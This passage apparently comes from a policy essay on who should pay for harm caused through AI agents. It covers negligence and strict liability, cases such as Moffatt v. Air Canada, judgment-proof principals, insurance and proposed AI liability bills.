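Suppose the firm with the sales campaign can pay 10 for checks that cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6%, and the expected harm from 200 to 120. Under a negligence rule, a firm that pays for these checks owes nothing for the remaining harm. The campaign costs it 5 + 10 + 10 = 25, so it goes ahead, at a net loss to society of 35. Under strict liability, the firm also owes the remaining 120, which raises its cost to 145, so it drops the campaign. The two rules differ here because of Shavell's distinction between care and activity. If cheap agents mainly lead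 people to act more often, a rule based only on the care taken in each action will fail to address much of the harm.

### From a refund to a fatal crash

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The policy on another page of the same site did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

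Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

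Lawyers largely agree on the result but doubt the decision's weight as precedent. In a discussion-list message, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, says the decision goes one step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Rivers also applied ordinary negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might not have had to pay.

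A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that someone else was more to blame.

Suppliers may have to answer for delegated decisions as well. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers that used its screening tools rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that he could proceed with his claim against Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut" discrimination law. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

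In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon after its driver reached down for his phone. In August 2025, a Florida jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

None of these cases involved an AI agent that chose its own means to a goal. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents exist for damage by such agents, and that responsibility is harder to assign because both the developer and the user shape what an agent does. One analyst told Eastland it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. A principal deciding today therefore has to guess how much of the liability they would bear.

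### Principals who cannot pay

Even a clear liability rule fails if the principal can't pay for the harm. Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*. People who can lose only what they own will ignore any harm beyond that amount, so they take part in dangerous activities too often and may also take too little care.

The sales campaign shows both effects. If the disaster happens, it causes 20,000 in damage all at once. The table assumes strict liability and includes the firm's unease, valued at 10.

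| What the firm owns | Its cost with checks | Its cost without checks | What it does | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or more | 145 | 215 | Drops the campaign | 0 |
| 5,000 | 55 | 65 | Runs it with checks | −35 |
| 2,000 | 37 | 35 | Runs it without checks | −105 |

When the campaign cost 30 in staff time, before the AI agent, liability would have deterred any firm that owned more than about 8,300. With the agent, a firm must own more than 12,500 for the risk of losing it to outweigh the gain. Cheaper delegation therefore increases the number of principals whom liability can't deter.

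AI agents may also let people with little wealth run large operations. A company that wanted to contact a million people once needed staff, offices and capital, so it had assets that its victims could claim. One person with a subscription to an AI agent may soon be able to do the same without having any such assets. Rich companies can also limit what victims can claim by putting a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

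An AI system could conceivably do more harm than any company could pay for. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts act before such a disaster happens. If an AI system did modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay punitive damages based on the larger harm it had risked. The developer would then be penalized while it could still pay, but a court would have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe.

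### Should the developer pay instead?

Leading AI developers can afford far larger claims than most of their users, and they can make an agent safer for everyone at once. The proposed SAFE AI Act would therefore hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the bill as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. They also want civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

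The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill for American states that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

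Other proposals would also extend liability to users. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give developers and *deployers*, the companies that put a system to use, a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Despite its name, the bill is not White House policy, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents.

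Europe relies more on fines. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These fines punish breaches of the Act and don't compensate victims. Much like negligence liability, they give a supplier that follows the rules no reason to take any remaining harm into account.

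The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one after recent incidents with agents. A revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will not need to prove that its maker was careless. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those the customers in the sales campaign would suffer.

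Holding only the developer liable could weaken the user's reason for caution. If the firm with the sales campaign owed nothing for the harm, the campaign would cost it 15. The developer would presumably raise its prices to cover claims. If it could price each task by its danger, it would charge 200 for the campaign, and the firm would not run it. But a developer often can't tell how dangerous a task is. Suppose one task in ten is as dangerous as the campaign and the rest are harmless, so the developer adds the average expected harm, 20, to the price of every task. The campaign then costs the firm 35, so the firm goes ahead. A harmless errand worth 20 that takes 5 in effort now costs 25, so its owner gives it up.

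A rule about unintended actions would also make it easier for principals to deny responsibility. A manager who told an agent only to maximise profit could call its deceptive messages unintended and leave the developer to pay. The developer might respond by training its agent to refuse risky requests, or by making users agree to repay it for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. This would protect small businesses from a supplier with far more bargaining power, but it would also remove one way of making careless users pay.

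Dividing the liability keeps some incentive on both sides. In the sales campaign, the user's share would have to stay above 42.5%. A separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute would let victims claim the whole sum from any company in the chain, and each company's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. A victim could then collect from a rich developer even if the user was bankrupt. The AI LEAD Act, another bill in Congress, also works in the other direction, since a deployer may have to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

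### Would strict liability deter useful work?

Opponents of strict liability argue that it would discourage useful activity. The argument is strongest when outsiders share the benefit as well as the harm. Suppose an AI agent would bring a clinic 100 and its patients 60, but take 5 in effort and cause an expected harm of 120. Society would gain 35 if the clinic used the agent. Under strict liability, though, the clinic would bear all 125 of the effort and harm to gain 100, so it wouldn't use the agent. Clinics can recover some of the patients' benefit by charging more. The problem is worst for free tools and published research, because their providers can't recover any of the benefit through prices.

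Legal uncertainty can also deter useful work. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, from the European policy think tank CEPA, warns that AI products could cost more and arrive later in Europe, with small firms bearing most of the cost of compliance. It criticizes unclear and divided rules more than liability itself, and predicts that many victims will get little practical redress without credible rules.

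Some American legislators would protect developers instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill, would shield a developer from liability for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans. A federal proposal, the RISE Act, would also shield developers if they disclosed how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Openness may help users choose safer systems. But a shielded developer would not have to pay for harm caused by ordinary carelessness, whereas a negligence rule would make it pay.

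The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill limits the damage to useful work in another way, by covering only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The drawback is that it would not apply to the sales campaign.

### Insurance that makes poor principals pay

Compulsory insurance can make a principal with no money behave as if it could pay. If the law required the firm in the table to insure against the full 20,000, a fair premium would be 200 without checks and 120 with them. Either premium is more than the campaign brings in, so even a firm that owned 2,000 would drop the campaign. Most countries require drivers to carry this kind of insurance.

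Evidence from the oil and gas industry supports requiring insurance. Texas provided a nearly direct test of the judgment-proof problem when it began requiring producers to buy bonds, a kind of insurance, against their environmental obligations. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small firms then produced less and did less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

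But insurance can create its own moral hazard. If a more profitable campaign would bring in 300, an uninsured firm that owned 5,000 would run it and pay 10 for the checks, because they reduce its own expected loss by 20. If the firm has full insurance and the insurer can't see whether it makes the checks, it skips them to save the 10, and the expected harm rises from 120 to 200. If the firm had to pay the first 3,000 of any claim, it would make the checks again, because they would cost 10 and save it 12.

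Road deaths suggest that this effect can be serious. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used changes in American state laws between 1970 and 1998 to estimate how car insurance affects driving. More insurance made victims more likely to receive compensation, but Cohen and Dehejia found in 2004 that it also led to more deaths, which fits the idea that insured drivers take less care.

An insurer can avoid much of this by charging careful customers less. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks out of a public fund that charged every owner alike. A 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks fell by more than 20% when owners had to turn to private insurers, which based premiums on the condition of the tanks. So what the insurer can observe and price seems to matter more than whether the principal has insurance.

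Insurers have little experience on which to base a price for covering AI agents, and some prefer not to cover them at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes template policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in some professional policies. Losses are easier to insure when they don't all happen at once, as with ordinary car accidents. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a fault in one AI system that caused thousands of losses at once.

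An insurance exclusion gives a large company more reason to be careful, because it has to bear its own losses. A small company without cover becomes judgment-proof, so its victims get nothing.

Other firms sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a system performs worse than it did at first, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer has to test the system to set the baseline, which gives it some of the information that Michigan's insurers had. But the payout depends on the system's reliability and little on how boldly its owner uses it. Harm from a reckless instruction that an agent carried out correctly would not meet the policy's condition for paying.

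### Instructions, approval and records

Design can influence the principal before any harm happens. Blunt labels reduced cheating in the die-roll experiments, and a business tool could apply the same idea by turning vague goals into specific questions. Before starting a sales campaign, an agent might ask the manager whether its messages may leave out the cancellation fee. A manager who answers yes can't later claim not to have asked for deception. This makes the deception harder to approve in good conscience, and it leaves a written record that a court could use as evidence.

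A firm can also require a named person to approve risky actions. That person should be whoever chose the goal and benefits from it, much as American rules require a broker's chief executive to certify its trading controls. If a junior employee who only operates the agent signs, managers can blame that employee when an action goes wrong.

There is some evidence that accountability makes people check machines more carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer of its errors and followed less of its bad advice. But they had to explain what they had done, which takes more thought than clicking a button. A signature alone may achieve little. A 2012 finding that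 people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper a year later because of fabricated data.

Records raise s by making harm easier to trace, and delegating to a machine may leave more records than delegating to a person. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's promise. Moffatt had also discussed fares with an Air Canada employee by telephone, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal had only Moffatt's account of that call. If the employee had given the same wrong advice aloud, the case would have been harder to prove. Similarly, a manager who hints to a subordinate over lunch leaves no evidence, while one who hints to an AI agent leaves the exact words, even if they are ambiguous.

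Records deter cheating best when someone other than the person being checked keeps them. In a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, tax authorities audited thousands of randomly chosen people. Taxpayers had hidden around 40% of the income that only they reported, but less than 1% of the income that employers and banks also reported. By the same logic, an AI agent's log should deter the principal more if the developer or an auditor holds it than if the principal can edit or delete it.

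The EU AI Act combines these ideas for high-risk uses such as hiring. It requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A victim who discovers the harm after a year may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

No published experiment appears to test whether principals take fewer risks when they must approve an AI agent's risky actions by name, or when they are told that an outsider will keep their instructions. An easy first test could reuse Köbis and colleagues' dial and tell half the participants that a reviewer might later ask them to explain their setting.
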